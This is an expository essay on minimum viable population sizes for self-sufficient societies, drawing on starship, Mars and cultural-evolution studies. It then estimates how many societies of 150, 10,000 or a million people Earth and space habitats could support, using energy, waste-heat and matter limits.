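The anthropologist Cameron Smith arrived at a number more than a hundred times as large. In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), he gives 14,000 to 44,000 founders as the workable range and recommends 40,000, of whom 23,400 would be able to have children. His voyage lasts only five generations, or about 150 years. He worked backwards from the arrival, when he wanted a breeding population of about 10,000, close to what humans have had in nature. The founders had to be numerous enough to leave that many after inbreeding, bad luck and at least one severe catastrophe. "Do you want to just squeak by, with barely what you can get?" he asked a NASA working group, according to *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?*

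Smith and Marin later compared their methods in a joint paper, *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020). *World ships* explains the gap mostly by their different aims. Marin wanted the smallest viable crew, because every extra tonne on a starship is expensive. Smith expected a disaster, and people in a sealed ship have nowhere to flee. In a simulation for his study, several separate groups of 1,000 had room to grow to nearly 6,000, and one collapsed when a catastrophe left too few people of the right ages to pair off. The joint paper suggests villages of about 1,000 people travelling together, with 1,000 to 10,000 people in total.

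All these figures assume that people can never marry an outsider. The anthropologist John Moore's estimate of 150 to 180 founders for a 200-year voyage, recounted in Marin's *HERITAGE* (2017), drew on hunter-gatherer bands. Hein and colleagues object that real bands of that size always found partners in other bands, which is a serious objection for a starship. Societies on Earth, or in habitats close to one another, can intermarry. They then need thousands of people across the whole network but perhaps only a few dozen in each society, while a society that refuses outside partners needs thousands of its own.

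### Working hours

A group with healthy children may still have too few adults to do the work. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, estimated how many people could survive on Mars if supplies from Earth stopped. The settlers survive if

Σ r_i / n^(α_i) < H

where n is the number of settlers and H is the hours per settler available for work in a Martian year. For each activity i, r_i is the hours that one person living alone would have to spend on it, and α_i measures how much people save by sharing it. When α is 0, sharing saves nothing. Making metal takes a lone settler 5,640 hours and has an α of 0.6, so among 100 settlers it takes about 356 hours each. Salotti adds up 31 such activities, from growing food to organising meetings, and finds that 110 people are enough. A lone settler would spend about half the work on industry. Among 110 people,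 about half goes on raising children, health care, culture and other social activities.

Salotti's figure of 110 settlers doesn't follow from the numbers he prints. Sleep, meals, washing and rest take up 41.7 per cent of a settler's time, which leaves 58.3 per cent. He then takes off a quarter for children, the elderly and others who can do less, so the hours available should be three-quarters of 58.3, or about 44 per cent of the year. He took three-quarters of 41.7 instead and got 31 per cent. His list of activities requires about 250 settlers at 31 per cent and about 93 at 44 per cent. Both results are well inside the uncertainty, since his estimate of the hours for making metal alone has a margin of 3,800 either way, and he set the margins by judgement.

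These settlers do little more than survive. They live under a dome, grow food in greenhouses, and make iron, glass and spacesuits without computers or robots. Salotti expects them to need centuries to build a modern society. If machines took over the farming, mining, manufacturing, energy and building work, only the social activities would be left, and by his figures between three and nine people could manage those. Labour would then no longer set the minimum population, though this doesn't show that nine people would be enough for a society.

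### Skills and culture

Skills can disappear because too few people practise them. The standard example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there in the eighteenth century, according to Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012). Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that they had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. Tasmanians also stopped making bone tools. At one site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen by 4,000 years ago, and soon afterwards there were no bone tools. Fish bones vanish from the record at about the same time, although one archaeologist thinks those bones came from the guts of butchered seals.

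Henrich explains the losses by the number of people. In his model everybody tries to copy the most skilled person, and most copies turn out worse than the original. Now and then a learner does better, through luck or experiment, and a larger group has more such learners. The average skill changes in each generation by

Δ = β (ln N + 0.577) − α

where N is the number of learners, α is how far the typical copy falls short, and β is how widely copies vary. Skill holds steady when N equals e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, about 620 learners can keep the skill alive. If α is nine times β, it takes about 4,600, and 4,000 Tasmanians would slowly lose it.

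Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the history. They argue that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size has no effect when people learn this way. The only artefact archaeologists know Tasmanians gave up is the bone point, which takes little more than breaking a bone and grinding the end. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which are all harder to make. Of eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as a risky environment, only two found that population size mattered.

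Other work also counts against a simple population threshold. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less if complexity is defined by how much a thing's parts depend on one another. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment with paper planes. The planes flew farther over successive generations of participants when each learner had one predecessor to learn from, but not when each had two or four, possibly because the extra examples overloaded people's memory.

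Defenders of the population-size view reply that other studies link the number of people to the rate of invention. Contact between groups may matter as much as their size. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* reports simulations in which thinly spread camps kept their complex skills as long as they took up ideas from distant camps at least as fast as they lost their own.

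The critics' case about Tasmania is stronger than Henrich's, and his formula can't give a minimum population unless we know α and β for real skills. Hein and colleagues list the number of people a starship needs to preserve its knowledge as "unknown". In Henrich's model a skill survives only in living people, but capable AI would change that. A machine that could demonstrate bone-carving or heart surgery to any learner would make copying much more accurate and would preserve the skill after the people who knew it died.

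A machine could not keep a culture alive by itself, because that takes people who speak the language, sing the songs and argue about the rules. The Tasmanians are an encouraging example of a small population doing this. They numbered a few thousand, and the sea had isolated them for about ten thousand years, yet Vaesen and colleagues cite records of a rich repertoire of song and dance that lasted into the 1830s.

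### Factories and the AI that runs them

A hospital scanner contains magnets, chips and cables from a long chain of firms in many countries. Nobody knows the smallest set of factories that could make everything a modern town uses, because nobody has had a reason to build it.

Starship studies give some idea of the upkeep. In a reliability model described by Hein and colleagues, the crew of a world ship, their term for a vessel that carries more than 100,000 people for centuries, would have to replace between one part every 20 seconds and three parts every second, depending on how reliable the ship must be. Three a second is about 95 million parts a year, or 950 for each of 100,000 people. They conclude that people couldn't keep up and that an automated system with advanced AI would have to find and repair the faults. A breakdown in a town on Earth is less dangerous, but the town's machines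 would still wear out. Salotti puts the life of vehicles, computers and robots at about ten years.

Much of today's industry is large because specialists need many customers. An engineer who knows one step in making one kind of valve can earn a living only if many factories buy valves. An AI system could hold the knowledge for every step, and copying it to a new society would take almost no resources. One workshop could then make valves in the morning and pumps in the afternoon, since nobody would have to learn a second trade. Large plants would still have physical advantages for some products. A small furnace loses more heat per tonne of steel than a big one, and a chip factory needs its whole chain of machines however few chips it makes. A small society would probably make its own bulky, simple goods and buy or stockpile its chips.

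A society is more vulnerable if it relies on AI that a supplier runs on its own computers than if it relies on imported chips. Chips that have already arrived keep working if the seller breaks off relations, but the AI supplier could switch off its system the same afternoon, or change how it teaches children or whose orders it follows at the waterworks. A thousand towns that relied on one such company would be more like its branches than separate societies. A town with its own copy of the system, the hardware to run it and several years' spare parts could reasonably count as independent, because it would have time to find another supplier. But if copies of one system advise every town, the towns may grow alike, leaving fewer different ways of life.

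### Three sizes for counting

For most of history, societies were small. In *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, Carneiro (1970) argues that people lived in self-governing bands and villages until perhaps 5000 BC, when villages began to merge into larger units, mostly through war. He later estimated that about 600,000 independent political units existed around 1000 BC. This widely repeated figure is a reconstruction that could easily be several times too high or too low. If the world then had about 50 million people, a common estimate, the average unit had about 80 people, and the typical one had fewer, since a handful of states held millions. Early farming villages were often larger. Hein and colleagues list villages from around the world that range from 18 to 6,000 people and average about 1,100. Today the 193 UN member states average about 40 million people, and the world's roughly 7,000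 living languages average a little over a million speakers.

The estimates below use societies of 150, 10,000 and 1 million people, which cover most of this range. The fixed need for equipment adds far more mass per person in a small society than in a large one. One starship design in *World ships* weighs 10 million tonnes without fuel and carries 100,000 people, or 100 tonnes a person, most of it shielding. The table is based on that 100 tonnes, as a generous allowance for one person's housing, farm and equipment, and on a weight of 100,000 tonnes for the smallest complete set of factories, a figure chosen purely for illustration. It also gives the number of doctors each society would have at 3.5 per 1,000 people, about the rate in wealthy countries.

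| People | Doctors | Housing, farms and equipment | Added by its own factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 or 1 | 15,000 tonnes | 667 per cent |
| 10,000 | 35 | 1 million tonnes | 10 per cent |
| 1 million | 3,500 | 100 million tonnes | 0.1 per cent |

A society of 150 can have its own rules, school, farm and form of worship, and everybody in it can know everybody else. But its members can't safely have children only with each other. When Marin simulated 150 founders under Moore's rules for births, the population fell to about 50 after 200 years. Under Marin and Beluffi's looser rules, it survived by tripling. A society of 150 would have at most one doctor, so it would need machines or neighbours for surgery. If it had its own factories, they would weigh nearly seven times as much as everything else it owned, so it is sensible to assume that societies of this size share factories. That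 puts F close to zero but makes each society dependent on trade.

A society of 10,000 could stop marrying outsiders with some confidence. Smith considers this the minimum for a starship, enough to "survive even a bad disease sweep" (quoted in Centauri Dreams, *Optimal Worldship Populations*, 2014), though the number he thinks safe is four times larger. Tuvalu, a member of the United Nations, has about this many people. Such a society could staff a general hospital, and it could keep a language alive, as the Tasmanians did with fewer people. It could not staff a modern industrial economy, so machines would have to run any factories it had. The factories would add about a tenth to its needs, or double them if the complete set weighed a million tonnes.

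A society of the largest size, about a million people, can sustain universities, an opera, a literature in its own language and nearly every kind of medical specialist, as Estonia does with about 1.4 million. At this size the genetic minimum no longer matters, and the fixed need for factories is very small compared with what the people themselves use. Without advanced machines, even a million people could not make all their own chips and jet engines. They would also disagree about more of the rules than a smaller group would, so someone who wants a very particular way of life is more likely to find it in one of a hundred towns of 10,000 than in a single city of a million.

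## How many societies could the Earth hold?

A little over 8 billion people live on Earth. They could form about 53 million societies of 150 people, 800,000 societies of 10,000, or 8,000 societies of a million. Even 8,000 is about forty times the number of UN member states, so today's population could form many more societies than it does now. How many more the planet could hold depends on how many people it could support, which scholars have disagreed about for more than three centuries.

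### Why the estimates disagree

The Dutch microscope pioneer Antoni van Leeuwenhoek estimated in 1679 that the Earth could support 13.4 billion people. The population scientist Joel Cohen collected 66 such estimates for his 1995 book *How Many People Can the Earth Support?* *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?* (Cohen 2024) reports that half of them lie between 4 and 16 billion. Those from the late twentieth century range from under 1 billion to more than 1,000 billion, and the spread has widened over time. Cohen thinks some estimates are more political than scientific, with high ones meant to show that population growth is harmless and low ones that there are already too many people.

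The usual method also leaves room for disagreement. Many estimates divide the most food the planet could grow by the least a person could eat (Cohen 2017), and both numbers depend on what people choose. The world's cereal harvest, about 2.5 billion tonnes a year, contains enough energy for 10 to 12 billion people, but in 2015–16 people ate only 43 per cent of it. Another 36 per cent fed animals, and the rest went mainly to industry. Cohen concludes that carrying capacity is a misleading metaphor borrowed from managing deer and cattle, which don't choose how to live. He is right that there is no single correct number, though a calculation for a stated standard of living and technology can still be useful.

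The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner estimated in 1975 when humanity would reach the limits of food, energy and territory. He used a formula in which population grows faster the larger it gets, reaching infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) redid his calculations in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, and most of his dates became centuries later. His limit on territory concerned how fast colonies could spread among the stars. The limits on food and energy apply to the Earth, and they don't depend on how fast the population grows.

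### Land, food and materials

People need little land to live on. At the density of Paris, about 20,000 people per square kilometre, everyone alive today would fit on 0.3 per cent of the Earth's land. Growing food takes far more. One hectare yielding 3 tonnes of grain could feed about 12 people on a vegetarian diet of 2,500 kilocalories a day, with nothing wasted. On roughly those assumptions, Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that today's cropland could feed 17 billion people, all land suitable for farming 60 billion, and all land of any kind 180 billion. If yields kept rising as they have since 1950, the figures would be 40, 130 and 400 billion.

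Plentiful energy would remove farmland as a limit only if somebody found a much more efficient way to make food than growing it under lamps. A person's food supplies about 120 watts, averaged over the day. If indoor lamps and crops together turned 1 per cent of the electricity into food, one person's diet would take 12 kilowatts, which is more than the average American uses for everything. A process that turned a tenth of the electricity into food, perhaps with microbes or direct chemistry, would need only 1.2 kilowatts.

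Most materials are abundant. The waste-heat calculation below gives a limit of about 120 billion people. At the previous section's figure of 100 tonnes each for housing, farms and equipment, they would need 12 trillion tonnes, equivalent to a layer of rock about 3 centimetres thick across all the land. Iron, aluminium and silicon are common in ordinary rock, but copper is much scarcer. If each person needed 200 kilograms of copper, about what people in rich countries have in use now, the total would be several times what geologists expect all deposits to contain. Engineers would have to use aluminium instead, or extract copper from much poorer rock, which would take more energy.

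The ecologist Salvador Pueyo generalizes this pattern in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). He argues that extreme technology would merge the separate limits on resources into a single limit on energy. With enough energy, people could recover metals that had scattered through the environment and manufacture goods with the properties that make people want a scarce plant or animal. The rows for land, food and metal would then disappear from the formula for N, and each would add to the energy that one person needs.

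Pueyo favours degrowth, which would replace the pursuit of a larger economy with sharing and redistribution. He warns that recovering scattered metals could take enormous amounts of energy. His argument works best for a society that recycles its metals before they scatter.

### Energy and waste heat

Supplying the energy is the easier problem. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues, 2024) assumes that solar farms generate an average of 5.4 watts per square metre of ground. At that rate, covering all the Earth's land with panels would give 80 billion people 10 kilowatts each but leave no land for anything else. More efficient panels, packed closely or floating at sea, would supply much more. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) considers fusion reactors that use deuterium from seawater and satellites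 that beam solar power to the ground, neither of which has an obvious upper limit.

However people generate the energy, nearly all of it ends up as heat. The planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it is warmer. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface and over day and night, which adds up to 1.2 × 10^17 watts. Suppose people decided that their waste heat should not exceed 1 per cent of that. The 1 per cent is a choice and not a physical threshold. It allows

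1.2 × 10^15 W ÷ 10,000 W per person = 1.2 × 10^11 people

or 120 billion. Ten kilowatts is about what an average American uses now. The total is nearly 60 times humanity's present energy use, or about six doublings, which an industrial explosion could complete quickly.

To estimate the warming, Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use the fact that a planet's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature. This gives

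ΔT = T × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

where T is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C), and q is waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight. With q at 0.01, the warming is 0.7 °C. Hein and Rudelle's simpler rule multiplies waste heat, as a share of all the sunlight that arrives, by 114 °C, and gives 0.8 °C.

Both figures are probably too low, because the models hold clouds, ice and water vapour fixed. Balbi and Lingam tested their model against climate simulations of the United States and western Europe. Their model gave 0.36 °C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. Climate scientists usually estimate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. At the same ratio, waste heat of 2.4 watts per square metre would cause about 1.8 °C of warming, on top of any that greenhouse gases had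 already caused.

Other writers accept far more warming. Hein and Rudelle stop at 7 °C, because beyond that some regions would at times be too hot and humid for a human body to cool itself. They expect greenhouse gases to cause 2 to 5 °C of that warming. By their rule, the rest would allow about 300 to 760 billion people using 10 kilowatts each. Stronger climate feedbacks would cut those numbers by more than half. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets the final limit at the point where waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water, but the heat would kill people long before that.

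Solar power changes the calculation less than it seems to, because panels on the ground can also warm the planet. Hein and Rudelle count them as adding no heat, since the sunlight was arriving anyway, but Balbi and Lingam object that dark panels absorb light the Earth would otherwise have reflected. On a planet that reflects 30 per cent of its sunlight, a perfectly efficient panel that reflected nothing would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. They call this a lower bound, because real panels are less efficient. A black panel that turned a fifth of the light into electricity would add 1.5 watts for each watt, more than a fusion reactor would add if only its electricity warmed the planet. Panels no darker than the surface they cover would add none, so the added heat depends heavily on where people put them.

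### Shading the planet

People could also cool the Earth by reducing the sunlight it absorbs. Balbi and Lingam list reflective particles in the atmosphere, shades in space and moving the planet to a wider orbit. To cancel waste heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, a shade would have to cut that sunlight by 1 per cent. A shade could raise the limit a hundredfold, though Mullan and Haqq-Misra point out that it could not abolish the limit and that running such a scheme also takes energy. If people blocked all the sunlight and replaced it with their own waste heat, the Earth would stay at its present temperature with 12 trillion inhabitants using 10 kilowatts each.

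People would live under a permanently dark sky and have to maintain the shade for as long as they used the power. Even partial shading would leave less light for plants and solar panels. It could also change rainfall, because the heat would come from where people lived instead of where the sun shone.

The table converts these cases into societies. The row for 30 billion people comes from Kopparapu and colleagues, who cite evidence that well-being may stop rising once energy use reaches about 75 gigajoules per person a year, or 2.4 kilowatts. They calculate that solar panels on 8.9 per cent of the land could supply 30 billion people at that rate.

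| Case | People | Societies of 150 | Societies of 10,000 | Societies of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's population | 8 billion | 53 million | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| Solar panels on 8.9% of land, 2.4 kW each | 30 billion | 200 million | 3 million | 30,000 |
| Waste heat at 1% of absorbed sunlight, 10 kW each | 120 billion | 800 million | 12 million | 120,000 |
| The same heat, 2.4 kW each | 500 billion | 3.3 billion | 50 million | 500,000 |
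| All sunlight blocked, 10 kW each | 12 trillion | 80 billion | 1.2 billion | 12 million |

These counts assume that societies share their factories. If each society ran its own, and the factories raised its power use by the same percentage as they raise its mass in the previous section's illustration, the number of societies of 10,000 people would fall from 12 million to about 11 million, and the number of societies of 150 would fall from 800 million to about 100 million.

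With 120 billion people, a society of 10,000 would have an average of 12 square kilometres of land, a square about 3.5 kilometres across. That average counts Antarctica and the Sahara as usable land and leaves none for wild animals.

### Room for wild nature

Many people would not accept an Earth filled to its thermal limit, because wild plants and animals need the same surface. The physicist Tom Murphy, on his blog Do the Math, argues that human civilisation depends on healthy ecosystems. If a sustainable society discovered a cure for cancer, he argues, people would live longer and the population would rise, so the society would have to reduce its population or accept a lower standard of living. "Prioritizing people and their wants over ecosystems is a losing strategy, in the end," he writes. Tucker (2020), in *We know how many people the earth can support*, claims that humanity passed the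 planet's long-term ecological carrying capacity long ago.

Superintelligence weakens the claim that people couldn't survive without wild ecosystems, since machines might clean the water and make the food. One of Murphy's readers adds that many clever people since Malthus have announced physical limits that turned out to be wrong. Neither argument addresses the concern of people who value wild nature for its own sake. Pueyo's substitutes would reproduce what buyers want from a species, but the species would still be gone. Better engineering can't settle Cohen's question of whether we want "a world of humans and cereals only".

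Protecting wild nature would require limiting total energy use as well as the area of towns and farms. If 120 billion people left half the land wild, they would live on the other half at about 1,600 per square kilometre, a density somewhat higher than Bangladesh's. Tall buildings and good transport would make that crowding bearable, but waste heat would warm the reserves along with the cities. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6 °C could be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide.

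### Why people might stop well short

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) compares ten scenarios for humanity a thousand years from now, built by combining political, economic, social and technological conditions and discarding inconsistent combinations. Energy use is below what the 1 per cent heat limit would allow in nine of the scenarios, and below today's level in two of those. In the tenth, artificial intelligences expand through the solar system and energy use is about 17,000 times today's. Ten invented scenarios can't show how likely any outcome is, but the only one to exceed the limit is also the one most like a world with superintelligence.

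Kopparapu and colleagues give a reason to expect people to limit their energy use. Living things might spread until they use all the available energy, or they might use only what they need to live well. If 2.4 kilowatts per person is enough for a good life, 10 billion people could live well with solar panels on 3 per cent of the land, and would not need to approach the thermal limit. The argument depends on the population staying near 10 billion.

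Mullan and Haqq-Misra point out that a group with slightly higher fertility can dominate a population within a few generations. This matters more in a world of many self-governing societies, each with its own customs about children. A single society of 10,000 that grew by 1 per cent a year, and found room for its descendants, would reach 120 billion people in about 1,640 years. The Earth would stay well below its limit only if every society chose restraint, or if a common rule capped how much land and energy each could use.

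## How many could the rest of the solar system hold?

Waste heat limits the Earth to about 120 billion people, since everyone on the planet warms the same air and ground. Settling Mars would roughly double the total. Mars has almost as much surface as the Earth has land, so at the same density it would hold about 117 billion people, and their waste heat would help warm a planet that averages about −60 °C. But people on a planet live only on its outermost layer, and the rest of its matter does little for them except supply gravity. The same rock could house many more people as the walls of space habitats, large sealed structures in which people live permanently and which usually spin to imitate gravity. Each habitat could also radiate its heat directly into space.

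### O'Neill's cylinders

The best-known designs for towns in space began in 1969 as an exercise that the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill set, almost as a joke, for the keenest students in an introductory course. *The Colonization of Space* (O'Neill 1974) argued that people could build pleasant, self-sufficient ones with 1970s materials, using rock from the Moon and later from the asteroids.

A spinning cylinder pushes on the feet of the people standing on its inner wall, which feels to them like gravity. Its strength is

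a = 4π²R / T²

where R is the radius and T is the time the cylinder takes to turn once. A cylinder with a radius of 3,200 metres has to turn every 114 seconds to match the Earth's gravity. O'Neill planned to start small and have each colony build the next. His cylinders came in pairs, so that their spins cancelled and they could keep pointing at the Sun.

| Model | Length | Radius | One turn | People in a pair | Earliest date |
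|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 km | 100 m | 21 s | 10,000 | 1988 |
| 2 | 3.2 km | 320 m | 36 s | 100,000–200,000 | 1996 |
| 3 | 10 km | 1,000 m | 63 s | 200,000–2 million | 2002 |
| 4 | 32 km | 3,200 m | 114 s | 200,000–20 million | 2008 |

The higher population figures are the most people that conventional farms in the habitat could feed. At that density, people would live in apartments overlooking fields. At the lower density, the largest model would have valleys with forests, lakes and room to fly gliders. Its crops would grow in a ring of small separate cylinders, each with its own climate.

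The strength of steel limits the size. Bands around the cylinder have to hold in the air and carry the weight of the soil and of the bands themselves. Leaving out the lengthwise cables, O'Neill's calculation gives their thickness as

t = P × R / (S − g × ρ × R)

where P is the outward push of air and soil on each square metre, S is the stress the steel can safely bear, ρ is its density and g is the Earth's gravity. With his figures, a cylinder 100 metres in radius needs bands a little over a centimetre thick, and one of 3,200 metres needs half a metre. At about 13.5 kilometres the denominator reaches zero, because the steel can no longer support its own weight. O'Neill thought that stronger materials, and magnetic bearings that let a stationary shell carry the load, could allow a radius of 16 kilometres and room for between 5 million and 700 million people.

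He also hoped this way of living would make people more varied. He thought habitats that grew their own food and collected their own power would encourage "small-scale governmental units, cultural diversity and a high degree of independence." A community of 200,000 that wanted to preserve its language could stay largely isolated. Anyone who wanted to leave could ride in a simple engineless vehicle that one habitat would throw and another would catch. If habitats were 200 kilometres apart, 4 billion people would be within seven hours of one another.

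The dates O'Neill predicted were all wrong. The independence he expected also depends on machines he didn't have in mind, because being self-sufficient in food and power doesn't mean being self-sufficient in chips or medicines.

### The weight of the shield

In the summer of 1975, a NASA study group spent ten weeks designing one such town, described in *Space Settlements* (Johnson and Holbrow, eds., 1977). The group wanted 10,000 people to have 67 square metres each and nearly normal gravity. It also wanted the town to spin no more than once a minute, because faster spinning can make people sick. That requires a radius of about 895 metres. With that radius, a cylinder of the proportions the group considered would hold 820,000 people and a sphere 75,000, far more than needed. The group therefore chose a torus, a ring about 1.8 kilometres across made from a tube 130 metres in diameter.

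The ring's structure would weigh 150,000 tonnes, and the radiation shield around it 9.9 million. The shield would protect people from cosmic rays, fast particles that damage living cells. On Earth, 10 tonnes of air above every square metre stop most of them. A thin wall can be worse than none, because the particles shatter atoms in it and produce a spray of more particles. The group chose 4.5 tonnes of rock per square metre of hull. A shield that heavy would tear itself apart if it spun with the ring, so it would stand still while the ring moved past at 87 metres a second, a metre or two away. The group thought engineers could manage this but did not study it in detail. It rejected using magnets to deflect the particles because the structure holding the magnets in place would be too heavy.

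Later work suggests that the shield was much too light. *Space Settlements* aimed for a dose of about 5 millisieverts a year, roughly twice Earth's natural background. *Orbital Space Settlement Radiation Shielding* (2018) calculates that in deep space, meeting even the 20-millisievert limit that many countries set for radiation workers would take 10 to 11 tonnes of lunar soil per square metre, or 6 to 7 tonnes of water or plastic. The 5 tonnes in *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, an MIT design from 1976, would also be too little. Habitats 500 kilometres above the equator might need no shield, because the Earth's magnetic field protects them, but only about 216 would fit in that orbit at O'Neill's spacing.

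A compact shape can save much of the weight. *Shielded Dumbbell L5 Settlement* (Janhunen, 2020) describes a pair of spheres that rotate around each other at L5, a point on the Moon's orbit where objects can stay in place with little effort. The radiation shield is asteroid rock, with a layer of water and a thin layer of boron to catch neutrons. The settlement weighs 89,000 tonnes and houses 200 people, with 60 square metres of floor each, so it would have room for a society of 150.

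The table compares the weight per person in four designs. The last column uses 10.5 tonnes of rock per square metre of hull, and the sphere's population is based on the torus's 67 square metres per person.

| Design | People | Tonnes each, as designed | Tonnes each, with the heavier shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill's Model 1 | 10,000 | 50 | 1,500 |
| NASA's torus | 10,000 | 1,010 | 2,300 |
| NASA's sphere, 900 m radius | 97,000 | 520 | 1,150 |
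| Janhunen's dumbbell | 200 | 445 | 445 (already included) |

O'Neill's first colony is so light because it has hardly any shielding. His largest cylinders would be better shielded, since their soil and steel weigh 7.5 tonnes per square metre and they hold kilometres of air, although the windows between the valleys would be a weak point. *View to the Future*, the NASA report's chapter on long-term development, also projects that habitats with more than 100 square kilometres of land would need no added shielding. About 1,000 tonnes per person is therefore a reasonable middle figure, and almost all of it can be unprocessed rock.

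### Matter and sunlight

Most of the asteroids orbit between Mars and Jupiter in a belt that weighs about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, or 2.4 × 10^18 tonnes. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Suppose each person needs 1,000 tonnes of matter and 100 kilowatts, about ten times what an average American uses and slightly less than O'Neill allowed. The formula for N then has two rows:

matter: 2.4 × 10^18 t ÷ 1,000 t = 2.4 × 10^15 people

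energy: 3.8 × 10^26 W ÷ 100,000 W = 3.8 × 10^21 people

Even if collectors turned only a quarter of the Sun's light into electricity, they could supply about 10^21 people. Matter is the tighter limit, since there is enough for only 2.4 quadrillion people, several hundred thousand times fewer. That is still about 300,000 times the present population, enough for 240 billion towns of 10,000. At the same efficiency, those towns would need to catch only about 2.5 millionths of the Sun's light. The collectors would add little weight. Sunlight in the belt is about a seventh as strong as at the Earth, so each person would need roughly 2,100 square metres of collectors, which would weigh 21 tonnes at 10 kilograms per square metre.

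The rest of the solar system would run short of matter before energy, whereas on the Earth rock was plentiful and heat set the limit. The energy supply alone therefore gives a misleading idea of how many people could live there. In a podcast interview with Wiblin, Carl Shulman, who studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that catching 5 to 10 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would give everyone alive about a million watts. He puts the solar energy and the capacity to get rid of heat in the rest of the solar system at about 2 billion times the Earth's. But the asteroid belt would hold only about 20,000 times as many people as the Earth could at its heat limit. Shulman is mostly interested in robots and computers, which need no soil, air or heavy shield. Digital people would also need far less matter for each watt they used.

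More matter is available, but using it would require taking planets apart. The table shows how many people each source would support if builders used all of it. The lightest case, 100 tonnes per person, is possible only in huge structures where thousands of people share one shield. The heaviest case allows each person a great deal of private land.

| Source of matter | Tonnes | People at 100 t | People at 1,000 t | People at 10,000 t | Towns of 10,000 (1,000 t each) |
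|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 2.4 × 10^11 |
| Kuiper Belt (icy bodies beyond Neptune) | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^13 |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10^20 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^17 | 3.3 × 10^16 | 3.3 × 10^13 |
| Mercury, Venus and Mars | 5.8 × 10^21 | 5.8 × 10^19 | 5.8 × 10^18 | 5.8 × 10^17 | 5.8 × 10^14 |

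Even if three planets were dismantled and each person had 1,000 tonnes of matter, sunlight could support about 650 times as many people as the matter could. Energy would become the limit only if people used more than 65 kilowatts for every tonne they owned.

*Space Settlement Basics*, from the National Space Society, which promotes space settlement, estimates that Ceres alone could provide living area equal to hundreds of planetary surfaces. Ceres, the largest asteroid, has about two-fifths of the asteroid belt's mass. At 10 tonnes of material per square metre of floor, it would provide about 630 times the Earth's land area. *View to the Future* estimates that all the asteroids could provide 3,000 times the Earth's area. That leaves only 5.4 tonnes of belt material per square metre if the Earth's area means only its land, or a third of that if it includes the oceans. Either amount is too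 little for shielding by the later estimates.

Small societies could have their own factories more easily in space than on the Earth. The illustrative complete set weighs 100,000 tonnes, nearly seven times what a society of 150 would otherwise own on a planet. In space the same society already needs 150,000 tonnes, mostly for its shield, so the factories would add two-thirds to that mass. The asteroid belt could hold 16 trillion societies of 150 that shared factories, or 9.6 trillion that each had their own. The factories might also serve as part of the shield.

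Even if all 240 billion towns orbited in one plane in the main part of the belt, they would be more than 1,200 kilometres apart on average. O'Neill's cylinders would launch a vehicle at 180 metres a second, fast enough to reach the next town in about two hours. Reaching a town on the far side of the Sun could take years, so people could in practice choose among some thousands or millions of nearby towns.

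### Would something scarcer than rock run out?

Each person's 1,000 tonnes of material must include enough of the particular elements that living things and breathable air require. Carbon-rich meteorites, which resemble most asteroids, contain roughly 2 per cent carbon, 0.15 per cent nitrogen and 0.1 per cent phosphorus. Suppose half the belt's mass has this composition, and the other half has the same share of phosphorus but almost no carbon or nitrogen. Each person's 1,000 tonnes would then contain about 10 tonnes of carbon, 1 tonne of phosphorus and 0.75 tonnes of nitrogen.

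Phosphorus is the usual worry for farming on Earth, but a human body contains less than a kilogram of it, and 50 kilograms per person would be a generous allowance for crops and soil. A tonne of carbon per person would cover bodies, plants, wooden furniture and plastics, but plastic radiation shielding would take hundreds of tonnes per person, so most people would have to rely on rock for shielding.

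Nitrogen is a limit because habitats need it for their air. The torus holds 44,000 tonnes of air at half the Earth's normal pressure. If half of that is nitrogen, each person needs 2.2 tonnes, about three times what their share of the belt contains. The belt would then support about 800 trillion people, or 80 billion towns. Air like the Earth's would need more nitrogen. For one very large habitat with such air, *Space Solar Power Review Vol 12 Num 3&4* puts nitrogen at about 1 per cent of the total mass, which limits the builders to asteroids at least that rich in it. The most nitrogen-rich common meteorites contain only about a third of that proportion.

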